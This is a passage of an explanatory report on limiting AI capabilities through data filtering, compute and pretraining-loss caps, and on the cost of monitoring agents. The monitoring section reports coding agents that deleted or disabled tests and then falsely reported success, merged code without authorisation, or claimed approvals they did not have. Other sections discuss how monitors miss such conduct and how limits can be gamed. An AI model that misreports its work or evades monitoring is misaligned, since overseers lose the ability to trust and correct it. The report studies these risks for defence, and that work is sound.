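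Testing the filter before training may not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the one that scored highest did badly on real training data. When they added it to their filter as a second check, the trained model had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer may therefore discover the failure only when the finished model answers questions it shouldn't, and then have to pay for another training run.

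A stricter filter catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained with enough computing power did best with no filter. Those experiments tested filters for low-quality text, so they are only weak evidence that discarding data on dangerous topics could harm a model's performance more as training runs grow.

Dual-use knowledge is a harder problem because better classification doesn't solve it. The virology that helps someone make a pathogen also helps others make vaccines. Removing such knowledge can therefore weaken related, harmless abilities. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, chemistry and biology suffered most. The company with the software agent would have the same problem if it tried to remove hacking. An agent that doesn't know how attackers break into programs will be worse at repairing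 the weaknesses they use, and customers may notice this only after a break-in.

Some critics conclude that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove a dangerous part cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making the knowledge harder to extract would still stop most attackers, who have limited resources. This is a good argument for using removal against casual misuse, but a weaker one where a single determined group could do catastrophic harm.

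A model can also gain the missing knowledge while people are using it, either by finding the facts online or by working them out from harmless ones that the filter rightly left in. Developers can easily test for the first by giving the model a search tool and repeating the test. Re-derivation is much harder to rule out, since a model that fails today may succeed with more time to reason or a better method of combining what it knows. Rathi and Radford do see one advantage for the defender, which is that a model working out a forbidden subject step by step will probably write more reasoning than one that remembers it, giving a monitor more to catch.

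Finally, further training can restore a removed ability. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and left viral proteins out of the training data. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this worsened predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. Further training on the withheld data then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The study measured prediction, and nobody yet knows how a loss of predictive skill affects the risk of harm.

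The risk that someone will restore a removed ability through further training depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them can refuse to train its model on dangerous material, so an outsider would have to steal the model or misuse a service that lets customers train it. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can restore the ability on their own computers, and the company may never find out. Yet filtering dangerous material out of the training data is most valuable for published models, because the developer cannot monitor them.

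### Planning and persuasion

Filtering and unlearning both require the developer to identify the text from which a model learns an ability. This is feasible for virology, which has its own journals and vocabulary, but much less so for planning or persuasion. A model can learn to persuade from advertisements, sermons, court judgments and product reviews, and to plan from recipes, project reports and computer programs. Filtering out all of that text would leave the model of little use for anything.

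Researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not on tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular facts. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Planning is more an ability than a tendency, but it doesn't come from a small set of documents either.

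An agent also learns to plan through reinforcement learning on long tasks, and this training may contain no document to remove. The developer could leave out those tasks, but training on them is much of what makes the agent useful, so the agent would be weaker overall.

Unlearning is no easier, because a model can forget particular examples and keep the general skill it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that learned from worked solutions to mathematical problems and then had to forget them. It might fail on those problems and still solve new ones. Similarly, if a developer chose a thousand plans as a forget set (the examples to be unlearned), the model might still be able to make new plans. Even retraining it without those plans would barely help, since the rest of the data also teaches planning.

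A developer may be able to remove the knowledge a model needs to use a general ability for a particular kind of harm. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research that describes effective ways for a model to deceive or sabotage. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about the traps that evaluators set and about how people monitor a model's chain of thought. A model trained this way would plan just as well but know less about how people watch it. Neither group tested the idea, and an agent with web access could look up much of the filtered information.

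## Setting a ceiling on training compute or measured ability

To set a ceiling for a whole field, governments or companies have to choose what to measure, set a limit that no system may exceed, and find a way to check that developers comply. They could measure the computing power used to train a model or the model's ability.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is easier to measure than ability because training happens on physical chips. An inspector can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can do in a second, the share of that capacity the run uses, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and works at 40% of capacity, the run takes about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

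The model's design gives a second estimate. For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, the number of operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. By this rule the *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. If a company's chip records and its model's design give very different totals, the inspector has a reason to ask questions.

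Sastry and Heim (2024) argue that computing power is a good place for governments to intervene because large stocks of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, and very few companies can make them. But they also warn that badly designed rules could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power. For instance, an inspector who checks what a data centre is running may see its customers' private work, and an agency that licenses large training runs decides who can build the most capable systems.

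A regulator can also apply a compute limit earlier than a limit on measured ability. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so the regulator can refuse permission before the model exists. By the time ability can be tested, the developer already has a model that someone could steal or misuse.

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't forbid training above those thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement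 learning as well as the original training run. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that courts and regulators could use training compute as a rough guide to a system's risk even where no law sets a threshold.

A threshold that triggers duties can be cruder than one that bans models. If the threshold for duties is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban at the same level would stop the model from being built. If either threshold is too high, dangerous models fall below it.

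Some researchers want a ban. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposed hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. The second cap is a thousand times the highest figure for the human brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy took from Bostrom, so it would allow far more computation than their built-in limits.

Governments could not enforce such a cap today. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 paper from MIRI, stopping dangerous training runs would require governments to track shipments of chips, gather the chips in registered data centres and inspect what runs there. The paper presents these measures as preparation, so that governments could call a halt if they decided they needed one.

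### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

The main weakness of a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years a cap of *C* operations allows a model that would originally have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations. With *g* = 6, a cap of 10^26 operations would allow after two years what originally took 3.6 × 10^27.

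To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by the same factor, lowering it to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which means halving it every four or five months. The right schedule depends heavily on the estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only tripled each year, the cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, and a regulator who assumed a factor of six would ban many models no more capable than the ones permitted at the start.

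Lower caps are also harder to enforce. With the chips in the earlier example, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 of them, which fill a large, conspicuous building. A 90-day run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations takes only about 900. Many universities and ordinary businesses could assemble that number, so inspectors would have to watch far more places.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that this problem already exists. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. If Kaplan counted operations as the California law does, the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall below the law's threshold and would have used less than a tenth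 of the compute allowed under Aguirre's cap.

Outside estimates of the training compute had been much too high. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce a cap from a distance using satellite pictures of data centres or totals of a company's chip purchases. An inspector needs the developer's own records and some way to tell whether they are complete.

Compute still matters, because at any given time a developer with more of it can train a stronger model with the same methods and test more new ones. But a cap fixed permanently at one number will become outdated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator known as Tenobrus, who thinks a score of the model itself is a better basis for limits than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

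### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a score in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a network to predict a very large amount of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a program that predicts text well needs fewer bits to record it. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare models by how well they predict, and he published figures for OpenAI's models.

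The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. An evaluator gives the pretrained model a text that it has not seen and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text with *n* predicted tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score zero. Perplexity itself is *e*^*L*.

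*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the loss, is 1.53. If a better model gave "chocolate" 40% and the other words the same probabilities, its loss would be 1.30.

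According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

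Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At that level, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. He says he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them yet. He suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

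Limiting loss is attractive because loss improves when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm as well as when they use more chips. If a company reached a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the expected compute, a limit at 0.70 would still apply, but a compute cap would not. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can also measure loss during the run and stop before reaching the limit.

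Deciding where to set the limit is much harder. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can design a virus or break into a bank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledged this problem, and also that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so the loss cannot reach zero, and reducing it by 0.05 near its minimum may be much harder than making the same reduction earlier.

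### How fast the loss is falling

The OpenAI figures appear to show a sudden acceleration, so they would matter even if nobody adopted a limit. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, analysed them in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The losses were all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Before the break the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, seven times as fast.

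At the newer rate, OpenAI would take five or six months to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. At the earlier rate, it would take around three years. A limit set 0.05 below the best current model would give companies four months to prepare if the newer rate holds, or more than two years if the earlier one does. An international negotiation could easily take longer than four months.

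The exact multiple is uncertain because the line after the break is based on less than a year of models. METR estimates a multiple of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

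The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The bend in the graph coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is largely OpenAI catching up, and the curve should flatten once the company has used up its backlog of research. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

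Anthropic's figures only partly support the idea of a general acceleration. Its loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss kept improving in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That pattern fits gw's story quite well.

Tests of what models can do show no matching break, which is a problem for the proposed measure. Techkoll reports that neither METR's index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, sped up when the improvement in OpenAI's loss did. In a tentative note published by METR, three of its researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning. Benchmark scores can rise as that skill improves while the loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models have relied on that skill and on the ability the loss measures in different proportions over time.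 If the note is correct, the loss measures only one source of a model's ability, and a limit on it would not restrict the other.

### Making the scores comparable

A common limit requires a common scale, and per-token loss is not one because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on the day of Pachocki's post that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The extra tokens lower the loss per token of Anthropic's models and make those models look closer to any fixed limit.

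Suppose two models predict a document equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one company's method splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90. If the other company's method splits it into 1,300, the same total is averaged over more tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

The arithmetic for correcting this is easy. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* converts scores to a shared baseline by dividing the total for the whole text by one agreed number of tokens. In the example, 1,300 × 0.69 gives roughly the original 900, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.90 for both models. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Davidmanheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Davidmanheim accepted that Pachocki's wording left room for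 an adjustment, but thought a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why its rule needs changing.

OpenAI tests its models on a private sample of its own code, and Anthropic uses other private data. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. OpenAI's choice of code also raised the suspicion that its recent models do well because they trained on more code, not because they predict text better in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested publicly available models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three sets of scores were strongly correlated. The choice of text therefore made little difference to his results, although scores on individual datasets agreed less closely.

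*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) predicts that an independent body could fairly easily build a single test set for all the leading companies. This seems right, because making results comparable is an organisational problem that companies could solve if they wanted a common limit. Harder problems arise when a company wants to avoid the limit.

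### Gaming the score

Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on loss gives a company that wants to keep developing a reason to make its model do badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

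An inspector would notice that trick at once, but others are harder to notice. A model's loss depends on how confident it is as well as on how often it is right. In a test where every token has only two possible values, one model might choose correctly 70% of the time and give its choices a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.61. Another might choose correctly 75% of the time but give its choices a probability of 95%. Its confident mistakes would raise its loss to 0.79, although it is the more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

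A developer could therefore raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, without changing which token it gives the highest probability. An auditor who knew to look for this could correct it by rescaling the probabilities. The same paper proves that if a compact model of the standard design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. Because this result is about particular sequences, it matters less for an average over a large, varied test set than for an average over a small one.

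Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the company's training code and data, and briefly train its models further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They admit that some cases would remain unclear. A company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words. Its models would then do worse on a test of predicting the next token, and nobody could be sure whether the company had broken the rules.

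Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a particular dataset. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that a numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a rule requiring a company to write a convincing safety case before going further. They also expect that people would usually notice flagrant cheating and could then amend the rule.

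### Ability that the loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect any ability that stage adds. Pachocki acknowledged this gap, and Kaplan used OpenAI's own numbers to show how large it is. According to Faisal, Kaplan compared the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
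|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Much of that rise comes from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used far more for o1 and o3 than for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

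Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates the least a model will be able to do, but not the most. This is a serious defect in a ceiling, which is meant to limit the most a model can do. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If a rule in 2023 had set the minimum loss just below GPT-4's, it would have allowed nearly all of the progress OpenAI made between the two models.

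*nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that the best models' scores on the Epoch index began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement for Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which the two companies adopted at different times.

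Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best published models as a group. Progress outside pretraining therefore continued at 52% of the full rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

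If these results apply to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they do, since the companies' unpublished models may behave differently. The 52% estimate also comes from a period when developers could improve their models through either pretraining or reinforcement learning. If a rule closed off pretraining, they would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, and the estimate might be too low.

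A limit on loss may also be too high. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token provides about three bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a long problem, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. For the longest tasks, it is closer to one bit per million tokens. The essay suggests that this is why reinforcement learning produces great skill in the subjects that developers train on and less improvement elsewhere. Under a limit on loss, models might become very strong programmers and mathematicians without gaining the breadth that more pretraining would have brought.

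That would be little reassurance if one of the narrow skills were AI research. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that developers could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a model could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. Companies would have good reason to choose this skill first, since they already train their models heavily on programming.

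The shift towards reinforcement learning could also make models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's worry that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on this stage of training, which has alignment problems of its own. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its makers never intended. A company could respond to the limit by pretraining a smaller model and optimising it much harder, and the result might be as capable as the larger model but worse behaved. This prediction is untested because nobody has tried such a limit.

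The measure's defenders mostly accept these criticisms but deny that they are decisive. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR analysts, called the measure a natural thing to track and to build limits around. Larsen and colleagues think the gap makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, provided that companies don't adopt it in place of something better. They think getting companies to accept any common standard would be valuable, because people could later extend it to reinforcement learning. Ivanov notes that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

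Kaplan would rather measure the finished model. He suggests combining a general capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results, including those for models that the public cannot use. A score such as the Epoch index would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But it is available only after the company has trained the model, and it depends on the model performing at its best. A company might not draw out a model's full ability, and better software tools could raise that ability after the test.

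Limits on compute and limits on loss miss different kinds of progress. A rule that counts operations can include those spent on reinforcement learning, as California's does, but it misses gains in efficiency. A limit on loss captures better pretraining algorithms but misses reinforcement learning. A regulator could combine a compute cap, which inspectors can enforce before a run, with regular measurements of ability that show when to lower the cap. Someone would still need the authority to keep lowering it while companies argued that the latest measurements were misleading.

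### Limiting the research as well as the model

Any ceiling on finished models leaves developers free to keep improving their methods. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, then after a one-year limit a company could train a model as though it had six times as much computing power, and progress that had seemed to stop would arrive all at once. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang, and point out that it could be released before the limit ends if the methods leak or a company breaks the agreement.

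Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a fatal objection to limits on how capable a model may be. He wants to restrict AI research and development itself. If a company under a capability limit keeps collecting better algorithms and China steals them, he expects the slowdown would probably end abruptly. He prefers compute caps, followed by deployment lags, which make developers wait before they use a new model.

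His case for compute caps differs from the usual one. A cap on each training run has little effect on research, since a company can test new ideas in thousands of small runs under the cap. To slow the growth of knowledge, a cap would have to cover the total computing power a company uses to develop better models. Researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments and should find fewer improvements. Efficiency would still improve somewhat, but the cap would become less effective more slowly.

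An inspector could count a company's chips under such a rule, but would also have to know what the company was using them for. A data centre may serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night, and an experiment on how models learn may help safety as much as capability. Total caps also create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues consider a policy that moves computing power away from capability research, and note that companies could move it back and make a sudden leap. Deployment lags leave companies with finished models they have not yet used.

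They therefore don't regard overhang as a reason to reject limits altogether. A limit is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and governments might lift the limit gradually or never. But they would be much more enthusiastic about Pachocki's proposal if it also restricted work on pretraining algorithms.

Stein-Perlman also raises an objection that applies to his own policy too. He doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. A government would need such evidence to lift a compute cap responsibly, just as Pachocki's developers would need it to go past a limit on loss.

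## Setting up monitoring and counting its cost

A developer can start monitoring its own systems without asking anyone, while a limit on a whole field requires governments or companies to agree. The systems keep all their abilities, so customers don't lose useful functions in advance. But a monitor costs money for as long as the system runs, and somebody has to be ready to act on its alarms.

### What a monitor can watch

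According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute, monitoring can reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Bengio and colleagues list five things to monitor: the hardware, the requests sent to the model, its internal activity, its chain of thought and its outputs. For agents, the actions they take are a sixth.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
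|---|---|---|
| Requests | A user who wants help with a weapon or a scam | Harm that nobody asked for |
| Chain of thought | An intention to misbehave, before the system acts | Plans that the model doesn't write down |
| Internal activity | Signs of danger that don't appear in the text | Kinds of harm missing from the monitor's training examples |
| Outputs | Dangerous instructions | False statements that sound plausible |
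| Actions | Deleted files, sent messages, changed permissions | The purpose of a command that looks ordinary |
| Computing power | A large job that nobody approved | What the job is for |

A system's outputs can contradict its reasoning and its actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of software tests. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it, then reported that it had converted the tests. It had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the final report would have found nothing wrong, but one that read the reasoning or compared the files could have noticed the missing test.

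Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly did so. In those cases a log of commands would show the disabled test, but only the chain of thought would show that the agent had recognised the problem.

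*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking for this kind of evidence, though it says the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening.

Tracking computing power gives the least information about what a system is doing, but a data centre manager could use it to notice, without reading any customer's files, that an agent was using a thousand chips for a job that needs ten.

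### Classifiers, AI reviewers and people

The cheapest kind of monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that reuses numbers the model has already calculated. Each layer of the model produces a list of such numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

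Here *x* is the model's internal activity, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer finds *w* and *b* by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations to read the same token, some 21,000 times as many. The team trained its probes on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm. But using a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, and its score comes without an explanation.

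A language model is a slower but more versatile monitor. It can read the customer's instructions and work out that a deletion that looks alarming is what the customer asked for. Taylor and colleagues report that developers now commonly use language models to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, so monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to test whether the monitors are trustworthy.

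People are the best judges of what a company would want, but they do badly at approving a long series of routine actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped paying attention.

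A test described by hyrax.dev is better evidence. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Even early in a session, the testers stopped only about 17%, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so tiredness explains only part of the result. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too large to dismiss. hyrax.dev also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people may give more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

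Developers often combine all three kinds of monitor so that the more expensive ones check only suspicious cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people.

### From a definition of harm to the power to stop

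The company with the software agent must first decide what counts as harm. The definition needs to be more specific than "anything bad" for a classifier to apply it, but broader than a list of forbidden commands, which would miss the same damage done another way. gu-log (2026) describes an example from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier determines whether a command can run without the user's approval. It has more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Users specify which websites, code collections and storage count as internal. They can also make exceptions, such as letting the agent install software that a project already lists.

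The definition helps the company choose which signals to monitor. The command log is enough to detect an unauthorised deletion, but to catch a false report of success, the monitor must also compare the report with the files. Watching more signals usually means reading more of the customers' private material, and some customers don't allow an AI provider to keep any of it. Anthropic began a public trial of misuse detection for such customers in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Keeping no records protects privacy, but makes it harder to reconstruct an incident discovered a month later.

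Most monitors produce a score, so the company also has to choose the threshold at which the score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. The company can first decide how many false alarms it can handle, then set the threshold to match. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers, they set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many harmful answers got past it.

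An alarm must reach a person or program with the power to act on it. Bengio and colleagues list possible responses, including logging the event, altering or removing the harmful content, and triggering an automatic shutdown or human override. A reviewer on night duty should be able to suspend the agent and cancel its passwords without first finding a manager. The company should also decide in advance who may switch the agent back on, to guard against the impatient managers Bostrom describes.

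### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose 10 of the agent's million daily actions are harmful. The company installs a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If *N* is the number of actions, *H* the number of harmful ones, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the number of alarms is

*A* = *H* × (1 − *m*) + (*N* − *H*) × *f*

The monitor catches 9 harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each takes more than 830 hours, which is over 100 people's work every day. That is far less than the 16,700 hours needed to check every action for a minute. But only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, and reviewers who see so few real cases may soon start dismissing alarms by habit.

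Improving the first monitor would help, but adding a second is often easier. Suppose the company sends every alarm to a slower, more capable model that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 108 alarms remain, of which 8 are real, and reviewing them takes 9 hours. The second monitor reads only 1% of the agent's actions, so the company can afford to run a much larger model. However, the company misses one more harmful action on a typical day, so about two of the ten now get through, or some 700 a year.

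This calculation assumes that the second monitor can correct the first one's mistakes. If both are similar models reading the same log, the same harmless commands may trigger false alarms in both. A second monitor that kept half of the false alarms would leave 5,000 to review, which would take more than 400 hours. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also worked considerably better than using either alone.

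Anthropic tested the first stage of auto mode alone and then both stages together. The results, as summarised by gu-log, show the same trade-off in a real product.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

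At these rates, the first stage alone would needlessly interrupt the company's agent about 85,000 times a day. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 4,000, but if the company's harmful actions resembled the 52 real cases, it would also raise the average number missed each day from 0.7 to 1.7. The company might accept this if the harm were an untidy code change, but not if it were the loss of a customer's database, so it could set a different threshold for each kind of harm.

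How common the harm is matters as much as how good the monitor is. Suppose the company monitors whole sessions for severe misrepresentation, and it occurs in 2% of them, the rate Zhang found. In 10,000 sessions, the original monitor would raise 180 true alarms and 98 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be real, even though the monitor's miss and false alarm rates are unchanged. So a monitor that works well against frequent misconduct may be unusable against a rare catastrophe.

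### Measuring what the monitor misses

Reviewers can easily count false alarms because they see them, but they don't see the harmful actions that the monitors miss. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions hardly helps when harm is this rare. With two harmful actions a day getting past both monitors, a team that checked 10,000 unflagged actions daily would find one about every seven weeks. At a minute per action, those checks would take 167 hours of work a day.

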